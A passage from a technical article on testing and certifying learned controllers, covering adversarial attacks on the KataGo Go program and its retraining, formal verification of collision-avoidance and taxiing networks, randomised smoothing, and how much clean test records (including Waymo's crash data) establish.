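A reading error of size $b$ changes the action by $kb$, so the penalty is lower for a smaller $k$ and would be lowest at $k=0$, when the aircraft ignores the camera altogether. Halving $k$ from 0.1 to 0.05 helps against random errors. If these are typically about a metre, the aircraft wanders about 16 cm from the line instead of 23 cm. But a constant error of one metre still takes the aircraft a metre off the line. It only drifts more slowly, passing half a metre after 14 steps instead of 7.

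Nakanishi and colleagues therefore argue that training must go beyond keeping the output steady and account for long-term effects, as in the choice of bridge. The usual method alternates between training an adversary against the fixed controller and training the controller against the fixed adversary, which roughly doubles the practice needed. Nakanishi and colleagues instead estimate the worst adversary from the controller's existing predictions of future reward, so their method needs no extra practice runs.

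### Changes that the training left out

Most of this work protects against small errors in what the controller observes. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats disturbed actions as a separate problem, in which the controller chooses the correct action but the motors carry out a different one. A controller trained to ignore noise in its images therefore also needs to be tested with weak motors or late commands.

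Large but realistic changes to the image are another gap. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to produce false views that look natural and are consistent with what the controller saw before. One version can remove a pedestrian from the view of a simulated car. The attacker has access to the true state, the controller and its defences.

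When this version attacked every step, the score of a Pong controller trained with the penalty fell from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. In a driving simulator, the undefended controller scored 40.3 without an attack and 9.8 under attack, while the penalty-trained controller scored 5.4 under attack. The penalty still helped in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, where the scores under attack were 19.4 with it and 1.2 without it.

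Retraining cannot fully fix the failure where the pedestrian is missing from the image, because driving on is the right response to an image of an empty crossing. The controller would need a memory of the pedestrian or a second sensor. The results still show that robustness to small pixel changes does not carry over to every change a person would find natural.

### A weak adversary that beats a superhuman Go program

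Researchers have tested retraining unusually thoroughly in the game of Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture groups by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo, a leading open-source program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before a move.

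In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its parameters, and it could only make legal moves. It first learned to trick KataGo, which was playing without search, into ending the game by passing too early. After the researchers added a rule against early passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

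They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more search than it needs to beat the best human players. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. The adversary loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

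### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. They later added more such positions. By May 2023 the old adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained program, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against retrained versions, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

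In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two further defences by training a new adversary against each defended program. The last column compares the computing power used to train each adversary with that used to train the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
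| KataGo, December 2023 (a different attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The adversary with the 91% win rate got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing. This attack did not use a ring. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and from the 65% adversary to the training. Against the May 2024 version, the first adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the second's fell from 65% to 3%. But a newly trained cyclic adversary won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits, so testing only the old adversaries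 would have made the repair look successful.

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. Each defended version soon beat the adversary it had trained against in over 95% of games at 256 visits, and it usually beat the earlier ones too. The defence did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences did.

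All the adversaries in those nine rounds used a ring, varying its size, its place on the board or the stones inside it. A person who has learned to beat one variant can almost certainly beat the others, by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. KataGo's network did not generalise this way, although its training contained many examples.

Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch to test whether the type of network was to blame. KataGo's usual network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. The transformer won two of three games against professionals, but a tuned adversary still beat it in 78% of games. That adversary's computing total is high mostly because it includes earlier training against KataGo.

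### Later attempts

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined both types of network. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original cyclic adversary beat the mixed network 23.91% of the time and a conventional network of similar depth 70.44% of the time.

That is an improvement against one opponent, but nobody had trained that opponent against the mixed network. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the pure transformer, but further training raised its win rate to 78%, even though the transformer searched far more in those games. The 23.91% is therefore best read as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

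KataGo's public update log lists larger and stronger networks up to April 2026, but no tests of them against cyclic attacks. Their greater playing strength is poor evidence that they resist these attacks, since the original adversary beat a program that was already superhuman.

### How to test a retrained controller

The Go results suggest a procedure that developers can also use for machines:

1. Freeze the retrained controller and run every old attack on it. A failure here means that the repair did not work, but a pass shows only that it works against known attacks.
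2. Train new adversaries against the frozen controller. Start one from the best old adversary and another from an early or untrained one. In Go, an early starting point led to the attack with the two stones, while later ones led to cyclic attacks that worked even against deep search.
3. Keep at least one new adversary out of all further training, so that it can serve as an independent test.
4. Test kinds of change that the training left out, such as a moved camera after training on pixel noise.
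5. Repeat the clean test and the full shift test.
6. Report how much computing power the new attacks used and whether they were still improving when the search stopped.

The last step matters because an adversary can improve suddenly. The original cyclic adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), then quickly found a strategy that worked against deep search. A tester with less computing time would have found nothing and might have called the program robust.

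*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) applies a similar cycle to robot software. Over eight rounds, AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. For the humanoid, the researchers compared four cases: no changes, the defence alone, the attack alone, and both together. Running the defence alone shows how much it impairs normal use, and running the attack alone shows whether the attack works at all. The researchers did not score attacks that failed on their own. Some attacks kept breaking the defences, and later ones targeted the new defence. Each machine had only one eight-round run, so the study is better evidence for the method than for any failure rate.

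### What robustness costs in ordinary use

The nine-round version of KataGo lost 66% of games to the undefended version it came from when both used 4,096 visits. The team had trained it against adversaries in 18% of its practice games and had accepted some loss of strength. KataGo's official training devoted well under 1% of games to attack positions, and its networks kept getting stronger.

Training simulated robots with the penalty often didn't reduce their clean performance and sometimes improved it. When Zhang and colleagues used another training algorithm, Hopper's clean reward fell from 3,302 to 3,068, while that of the four-legged Ant rose from 1,487 to 2,186. An approver can't assume that retraining will lower or raise clean performance, so they have to repeat the clean test on the retrained controller.

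### What Go leaves open for physical machines

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should favour the defence. The program plays far better than any person, the attacker can make only legal moves, and the most important attack was already known. They see no fundamental conflict between playing Go well and resisting attacks, whereas an image network may have to give up some accuracy to become robust. By this reasoning, physical controllers should be harder to protect.

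But the Go adversary had advantages that few physical opponents have. It chose every second move for a whole game and could practise against an exact copy of the program. Someone who wants to mislead a taxiing aircraft may be able to project one pattern onto the tarmac and may never get a second try. For causes that do not adapt, such as shadows, the more relevant finding is that KataGo quickly learned to resist any fixed attack.

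That finding supports retraining TaxiNet on shadows, but the retraining may not generalise. The shadow of another aircraft, or of the same aircraft on a wet runway, could be as new to the network as a slightly different ring was to KataGo. An adversary in Go seeks out variants that beat the network, whereas on a taxiway they appear only by chance. The protection retraining gives against natural causes therefore depends on how often such variants occur, which the Go win rates do not measure.

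## Proving limits on what the network can output

Retraining and testing both leave untried inputs on which a controller may fail. Formal verification covers those too, by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For a network $f$, a set of inputs $S$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, the claim to prove is

$$f(x)\in Y\quad\text{for every } x\in S$$

A verification tool can prove the claim, find a counterexample (an input in $S$ with an unacceptable output), or run out of time. Running out of time gives an approver no evidence for or against the network.

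### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

Suppose $y$ must stay below 0.3. The output is the distance between the two inputs, so its maximum is 0.2. A tester who didn't notice this could run a million random inputs, see nothing above 0.2, and still not have ruled out an exception.

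Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 0.2. The second ReLU has the same range, so the sum lies between 0 and 0.4. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 0.3. It allows for both ReLUs reaching 0.2 at once, which can't happen because their inputs are always negatives of each other.

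Case splitting recovers the lost information. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second ReLU gives zero and $y=x_1-x_2\le 0.2$. If $x_1<x_2$, the first gives zero and $y=x_2-x_1\le 0.2$. The two cases cover every input, so the limit holds.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of bound propagation, in which a tool carries bounds through the network layer by layer. Modern tools carry straight lines instead of plain intervals. For $z$ between −0.2 and 0.2, the graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the line $0.5z+0.1$. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

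$$y\le 0.5(x_1-x_2)+0.1+0.5(x_2-x_1)+0.1=0.2$$

The inputs cancel, so the limit follows without any splitting. The line lies 0.1 too high at $z=0$, and such gaps add up over many layers, so for larger networks a tool usually has to combine bounds with splitting. In this method, called branch and bound, the tool computes bounds, splits a case where they are too loose, and computes tighter bounds for each half.

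### Why the cost grows

A ReLU needs splitting only if its input can be positive for some members of $S$ and negative for others. Each of these undecided ReLUs doubles the number of possible cases, so $n$ of them produce up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$ when $n=300$.

Tools need to check far fewer cases because the first round of bounds settles many ReLUs, and a case needs no further splitting once its bounds prove the property. A larger set $S$ makes the problem harder because more ReLUs stay undecided. Rewriting a network to have more undecided ReLUs can also make the same properties harder to prove, even if its outputs don't change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes networks that a program called ReluSplitter has rewritten in this way.

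A tool can also split the input ranges to get smaller boxes. Halving the range of each input gives a manageable 32 boxes for five inputs, but $2^{10{,}000}$ when the inputs are the pixels of a 100-by-100 image.

### Collision avoidance

Early work therefore concentrated on networks with few inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft on turns. Its developers had computed the best advice for each situation in advance, but the table was too large for onboard computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the unmanned aircraft and the one it must avoid.

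In 2017 researchers demonstrated Reluplex by checking ten properties of these networks. Reluplex was the first solver of its kind built for deep networks, and it delays splitting a ReLU as long as possible. A typical property in this line of work, given in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, is that the network must not raise an alert if the intruder is distant and much slower.

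Such properties cover selected situations. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) checked more broadly. They worked out the region in which each piece of advice is safe, then used Reluplex to search for cases where a network gave the advice outside that region. They found thousands of counterexamples in networks trained to imitate a collision-avoidance policy.

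Cofer and two co-authors applied Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to a network that Boeing had trained by reinforcement learning and already flown in a controlled test. The network takes eight numbers, such as the distance to the intruder and its relative heading, and outputs a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second. It has only 128 ReLUs in total, in two layers.

The two aircraft were supposed to stay at least 2,000 m apart. Proving this for a whole flight was out of reach, so the researchers checked a single step at the boundary: when the distance is exactly 2,000 m, does the network ever choose a turn that reduces it? For an intruder on the right flying at the same speed, the distance does not shrink as long as

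$$\omega\,\Delta t\le\psi$$

where $\omega$ is the rate of turn to the right, $\Delta t$ is one second, and $\psi$ is how far the intruder's heading points to the right of the aircraft's own. If the intruder points 1 degree further right, a 2-degree right turn brings the two together. The condition is linear, which Marabou requires. The researchers looked only at values of $\psi$ between −3 and 3 degrees, where the network's choice makes a difference.

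Marabou found a violation for every intruder direction tested. In Cofer's summary, the aircraft does not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. The training simulation rarely reached that distance, so the network probably had little training there. Each counterexample is a single state, however, and the analysis did not establish that the aircraft would reach it in a real flight.

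The researchers also wrote down the expected behaviour in six kinds of encounter. Marabou proved that the network behaves as expected in one of them, always turning away from the intruder when the aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart. In the other five, including a head-on approach, Marabou found outputs that differed from the expected behaviour. A sensitivity check found a point where changing the scaled inputs by at most 0.02 switched the output from a strong left turn to a right turn.

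### Storing every mistake in a table

If the set of inputs is small enough, a developer can simply check them all. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that advise on horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. A Safety Net combines a network with a lookup table:

1. Run the trained network on every point of a grid that covers the listed conditions.
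2. Compare its advice with the original table, and store the correct advice for each point it gets wrong.
3. In flight, move the current state to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the store, use the stored advice; otherwise use the network's.

| System | Grid points | Network correct | Networks | Stored corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
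| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system is guaranteed to agree with the original table at every grid point, however bad the network is. A worse network only makes the store larger. The system also reproduces any mistakes in the table.

It also establishes little about the space between grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the direction to the intruder. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift an intruder 10,000 feet away by almost 800 feet sideways. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring points instead of rounding. An earlier Safety Net from 2021 handled this space better, proving agreement over 304,000 continuous boxes, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

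Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of their Safety Nets with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X, the wider family of systems, would need. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. A table with one byte of advice for each grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets themselves. The study is therefore better evidence for the guarantee than for memory savings, and Christensen and colleagues call it a demonstration of method, not a size estimate for the certified system.

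A full version of ACAS Xu would have an estimated 1.2 billion states in each of its parts. At 20 microseconds per state, which is roughly the measured speed, one processor could check a part in about seven hours. This kind of check is impossible for a network that takes camera images, because a 100-by-100 image with 256 grey levels has about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible values, and no table could hold the network's mistakes.

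### What current tools can prove

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Each question came with a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. In the original work, the 186 ACAS Xu questions took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the competition, each of them had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools answered them all.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table shows some of its results.

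| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

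The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verifiers had no trouble with the largest network, partly because some of the queries allowed only one pixel to change, but they could not resolve many queries on transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The organisers of the transformer test had also removed images that a basic method could verify easily, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.

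Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this usually makes it less accurate. One classifier in the competition was right on 83.5% of ordinary test images, and α,β-CROWN proved that it stayed right on 66% when each pixel changed by up to two grey levels. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to eight grey levels, the figures were 57% and 35%. Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, about 5% of 60,000 such checks were inconclusive.

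### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large for exact proofs, randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee. The controller makes many copies of its input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on every copy, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard bound in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the leading answer has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, then no change shorter than

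$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

The developer has to estimate $p$ from samples. Suppose $\sigma=0.25$ and all 1,000 noisy copies of an image lead to "turn left". Then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives an $R$ of about 0.62. If the change is spread evenly over a 100-by-100 image, each pixel can change by about one and a half grey levels.

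The guarantee is probabilistic because the 1,000 samples may be unrepresentative. Over a taxi run of 3,000 decisions, that confidence level allows an average of up to three invalid guarantees, though an invalid guarantee need not lead to a wrong turn. The method treats the network as a black box, so the mathematics works for a network of any size, but a larger network needs more onboard computing because it has to run 1,000 times per decision. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so an operator who installs the original network without the noise loses it.

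### From one decision to a whole encounter

Most of these proofs concern a single output. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) note in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* that researchers usually verify the ACAS Xu networks this way, outside the loop in which they operate. A sequence of advisories can still lead to a collision even if each one is acceptable when it is given.

Closed-loop reachability deals with this by tracking whole sets of states. The tool starts with every position the aircraft might be in, bounds the network's outputs over that set, computes every position those outputs could lead to one step later, and repeats. If no set overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for all the steps computed.

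The simplified taxiing aircraft, which removes a tenth of its estimated offset at each step, is easy to analyse by hand. If the network's error never exceeds $b_{\max}$, then

$$|e_{t+1}|\le 0.9\,|e_t|+0.1\,b_{\max}$$

With $b_{\max}=1.5$ m, the bound on the network's error is enough to prove that an aircraft that starts within 1.5 m of the line stays within 1.5 m, however long it taxis.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) used reachability to prove that horizontal and vertical networks inspired by ACAS X were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within stated limits. Looser limits led to potentially unsafe encounters, so the proof depends on how quickly the aircraft actually respond. Changing the penalties that determine when the networks issue an alert made some of them safe again. *Evaluation of Neural Network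 Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) covers five of the 45 original ACAS Xu networks, together with the logic that switches between them. The aircraft was safe in every scenario tried, even with some uncertainty about its starting position, but those five networks handle only encounters at the same altitude.

Reachability analysis usually computes sets that are a little too large, and over many steps the excess can grow until a set includes an unsafe state that the aircraft could never reach. A safety certificate avoids this step-by-step calculation. It is a function $B$ that is at least zero in every starting state, negative in every unsafe state, and unable to fall below zero while the controller is in charge. If a tool proves these three conditions, the machine can never reach an unsafe state.

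Checking the conditions everywhere takes a lot of computation. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) illustrate this with a grid in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. If each dimension of the state needs 100 points, six dimensions need $10^{12}$, whereas a single path through the same space needs about 100. They therefore check the certificate during operation, over only the region that the machine could reach in the next moments. This avoids nearly all the computation, but the check may fail when the machine is already moving, so the machine needs a safe fallback. The full check is now practical for small systems. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 certificate questions for control tasks with two to six dimensions, proving six and refuting six.

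### Working out what the camera network must do

The calculation for the simplified aircraft showed that the network's error must be at most 1.5 m. Compositional verification derives such requirements automatically by analysing the rest of the system without the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for TaxiNet. They divided the aircraft's sideways position and heading into three ranges each, limited steering to left, right and straight ahead, and worked backwards from the states in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

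For example, if the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the line and points more than about 12 degrees further right, only a left turn keeps it safe. The network may therefore give any estimate that makes the controller turn left, including "close to the line, pointing right", although that could be several metres wrong. This shows a developer which errors matter, which is more useful than demanding accuracy everywhere. The method also works with finer divisions, and the analysis took 82 seconds with 303 possible estimates.

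The proof shows that the aircraft is safe if the network meets the requirement. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet does. When they estimated its error rates from 11,108 images, the probability of it breaking the requirement at some point approached 1 as the run got longer. Breaking the requirement wouldn't necessarily take the aircraft off the taxiway, because the version of the requirement they tested assumes the worst about the aircraft's true position.

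### Images that nobody can define

The obstacle is again that nobody can define mathematically which images belong to a given position. A tool can instead handle the set of all images that differ from one photograph by no more than a chosen amount. This set includes images with slight camera noise but not those with a strong shadow or a crossing runway. A proof about a thousand photographs also does not extend to the next one.

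Researchers have tried to define more realistic sets of inputs. One benchmark in the competition moves a camera through a scanned room and tests whether a classifier still recognises the object in view. α,β-CROWN proved that it does in 93 of 100 cases, but for movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Heo and colleagues found that moving a robot's wrist camera by 3 cm, three thousand times as far, can halve its success rate. Covering 3 cm in a straight line would take about 1,500 such proofs. Allowing the camera to move and turn in every direction at once would require too many proofs to compute.

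Another approach, used in the competition's taxiing benchmark, is to connect the controller to a second network that generates images. The inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, so the tool handles four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools each determined, for all 60 test cases, whether the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula.

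These proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges. If the generator never learned to draw the aircraft's own shadow, the proof doesn't cover images with that shadow, and a poor set of test images could have the same gap. An approver should therefore ask for evidence that the generator's images match those from the real camera, which has to come from testing.

### Rounding errors and faulty tools

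A proof usually treats the network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from the onboard computer and get a slightly different output. If a proof leaves a margin of only a billionth, rounding can push the output on the real machine past the proven limit. In the two-input example, the margin between 0.2 and the limit of 0.3 is large enough that rounding hardly matters.

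The competition's organisers ran into this problem when checking counterexamples. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance on the inputs, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 they required the inputs to meet the specification exactly and ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. They concede that borderline cases may still give different results elsewhere. One tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. A developer can also prove a limit slightly stricter than required, by a margin larger than any plausible rounding error on the target computer.

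The tools also contain mistakes. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples. One tool had 955 of these, which its developer traced partly to a last-minute bug, and the winner had one. The second-place tool had none, although its two developers built it in two months, mostly by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write the code.

Mistakes are easiest to miss when there is no known correct answer to compare against. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while the competition's winner reported 123. This might be a real advance, but the test can't confirm it because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties on other tests. An approver who relies on a proof can ask for it to be repeated with a second tool, or for a written proof that a small independent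 program can check line by line. The organisers hope to require such written proofs in future competitions.

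## Deciding how much a clean test record is worth

Nobody has proved TaxiNet or most other camera-based controllers safe for every image their cameras might take. An approver therefore has to judge them partly on test runs, and needs a way to infer from a result like "500 runs, no failures" how often a controller could still fail.

### From clean runs to a failure rate

Suppose every run fails with the same probability $p$, and the outcome of one run has no effect on the others. The probability of $n$ clean runs is then $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely, so the tester rules out every value of $p$ that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is

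$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 500 clean runs, this gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. At an airport with 1,000 taxi runs a day, a 0.6% failure rate would mean about six failures a day.

The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. At 99% it becomes 4.6, and at 50% only 0.7, so the same 500 runs would give a claim of 0.14%. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, so a reviewer should always ask which level a claim uses.

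A record with a few failures also gives a bound:

| Failures in $n$ runs | 95% upper bound | For 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/$n$ | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4.7/$n$ | 0.9% |
| 2 | 6.3/$n$ | 1.3% |
| 3 | 7.8/$n$ | 1.6% |

Developers sometimes drop a failure from the count because they blame it on something other than the controller. If it was the only failure, dropping it lowers the upper bound on the failure rate by more than a third, so the reviewer should see the reason.

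### Targets that testing cannot reach

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains that engineers have traditionally required life-critical systems to have a failure probability between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. Showing that a system's failure rate is at most one in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

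Butler and Finelli's own example is ten times stricter, with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a 10-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure among them would still take an average of 114 years.

They also considered whether developers could fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation is even less reliable for a learned controller, because retraining on a known failure can make it worse, as happened with one version of TaxiNet.

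Kalra and Paddock did similar calculations for driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and it would have to do so without a death.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
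|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row needs more miles because estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, and deaths are rare. The mileage in the third row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The human rate also changes over time (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994), so a car that matches today's drivers may not match those on the road when the test ends.

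### How the assumptions fail

The bound holds only if the test runs are like the runs in service. Suppose a tenth of TaxiNet's real runs take place at dusk, and none of the 500 tests did. The tests then say nothing about dusk, where the controller might fail every time, so the bound on the overall rate is

$$0.9\times 0.6\%+0.1\times 100\%\approx 10.5\%$$

Retraining a controller can change the network's output for any image, so strictly speaking, the count of clean test runs restarts at zero after each update. An approver may still give the earlier runs some credit, but has to justify it.

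Test runs may also resemble one another. If a team makes ten runs a day for 50 days, each day's ten runs share weather, and in the worst case they all succeed or fail together. The record then contains 50 independent trials instead of 500, and the bound rises to 6%. Repeating an identical simulated run adds nothing, because a network with fixed parameters gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

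An attacker doesn't choose conditions at random. Random noise never drove Fan and colleagues' wheeled robot off its track, but an attack of the same size usually did. If one input in a billion causes a failure, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The 3/$n$ bound therefore holds only when nobody is attacking the controller.

The number of versions a developer tries also affects how much a clean series is worth. Suppose a developer tests one version after another until one completes 500 runs without failing. Even if every version fails in 0.6% of runs, each has a 5% chance of a clean series, so the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%. A reviewer should therefore ask how many series came before the clean one, or have the final version tested again.

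### What Waymo's 271 million miles establish

Few learned systems have a longer public record than Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, all in five US metropolitan areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure is adjusted for injury crashes not reported to the police and for where in each city Waymo's cars drive.

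Chance cannot explain a difference that large. The rate corresponds to about 180 injury crashes, and random variation in a count of that size is about 15% either way. If the human figure is right, the true reduction would be roughly 80% to 85%. The count is also large enough to separate types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower.

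Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two results don't contradict each other, because the Institute's study covered police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024.

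There is less evidence about rarer events. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had 58. The 95% upper bound for three events is 7.8, so this reduction is also real. At the national rate, human driving over the same distance would involve about three deaths, so even with no deaths, the distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock require. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes and doesn't report them as a separate category.

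The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles on them, and includes no city that gets much snow. California's freeway ban of November 2026 therefore does not contradict the 82% figure. The cars that entered the closed lanes hit nothing, so a count of crashes would have missed the problem even if it had included freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and more miles on city streets would not show that.

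Waymo also combines miles from many versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new version judged only on its own miles would have to drive about 14 million without a serious crash to show that it was no worse. Waymo answers that it assesses each version by other methods before release and uses its crash record to check those methods afterwards.

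Finally, the record covers the whole service, including the remote staff who give the cars information in unusual situations and the conventional software around the networks, so an operator who bought only the networks could not claim the 82%.

### Getting more from fewer runs

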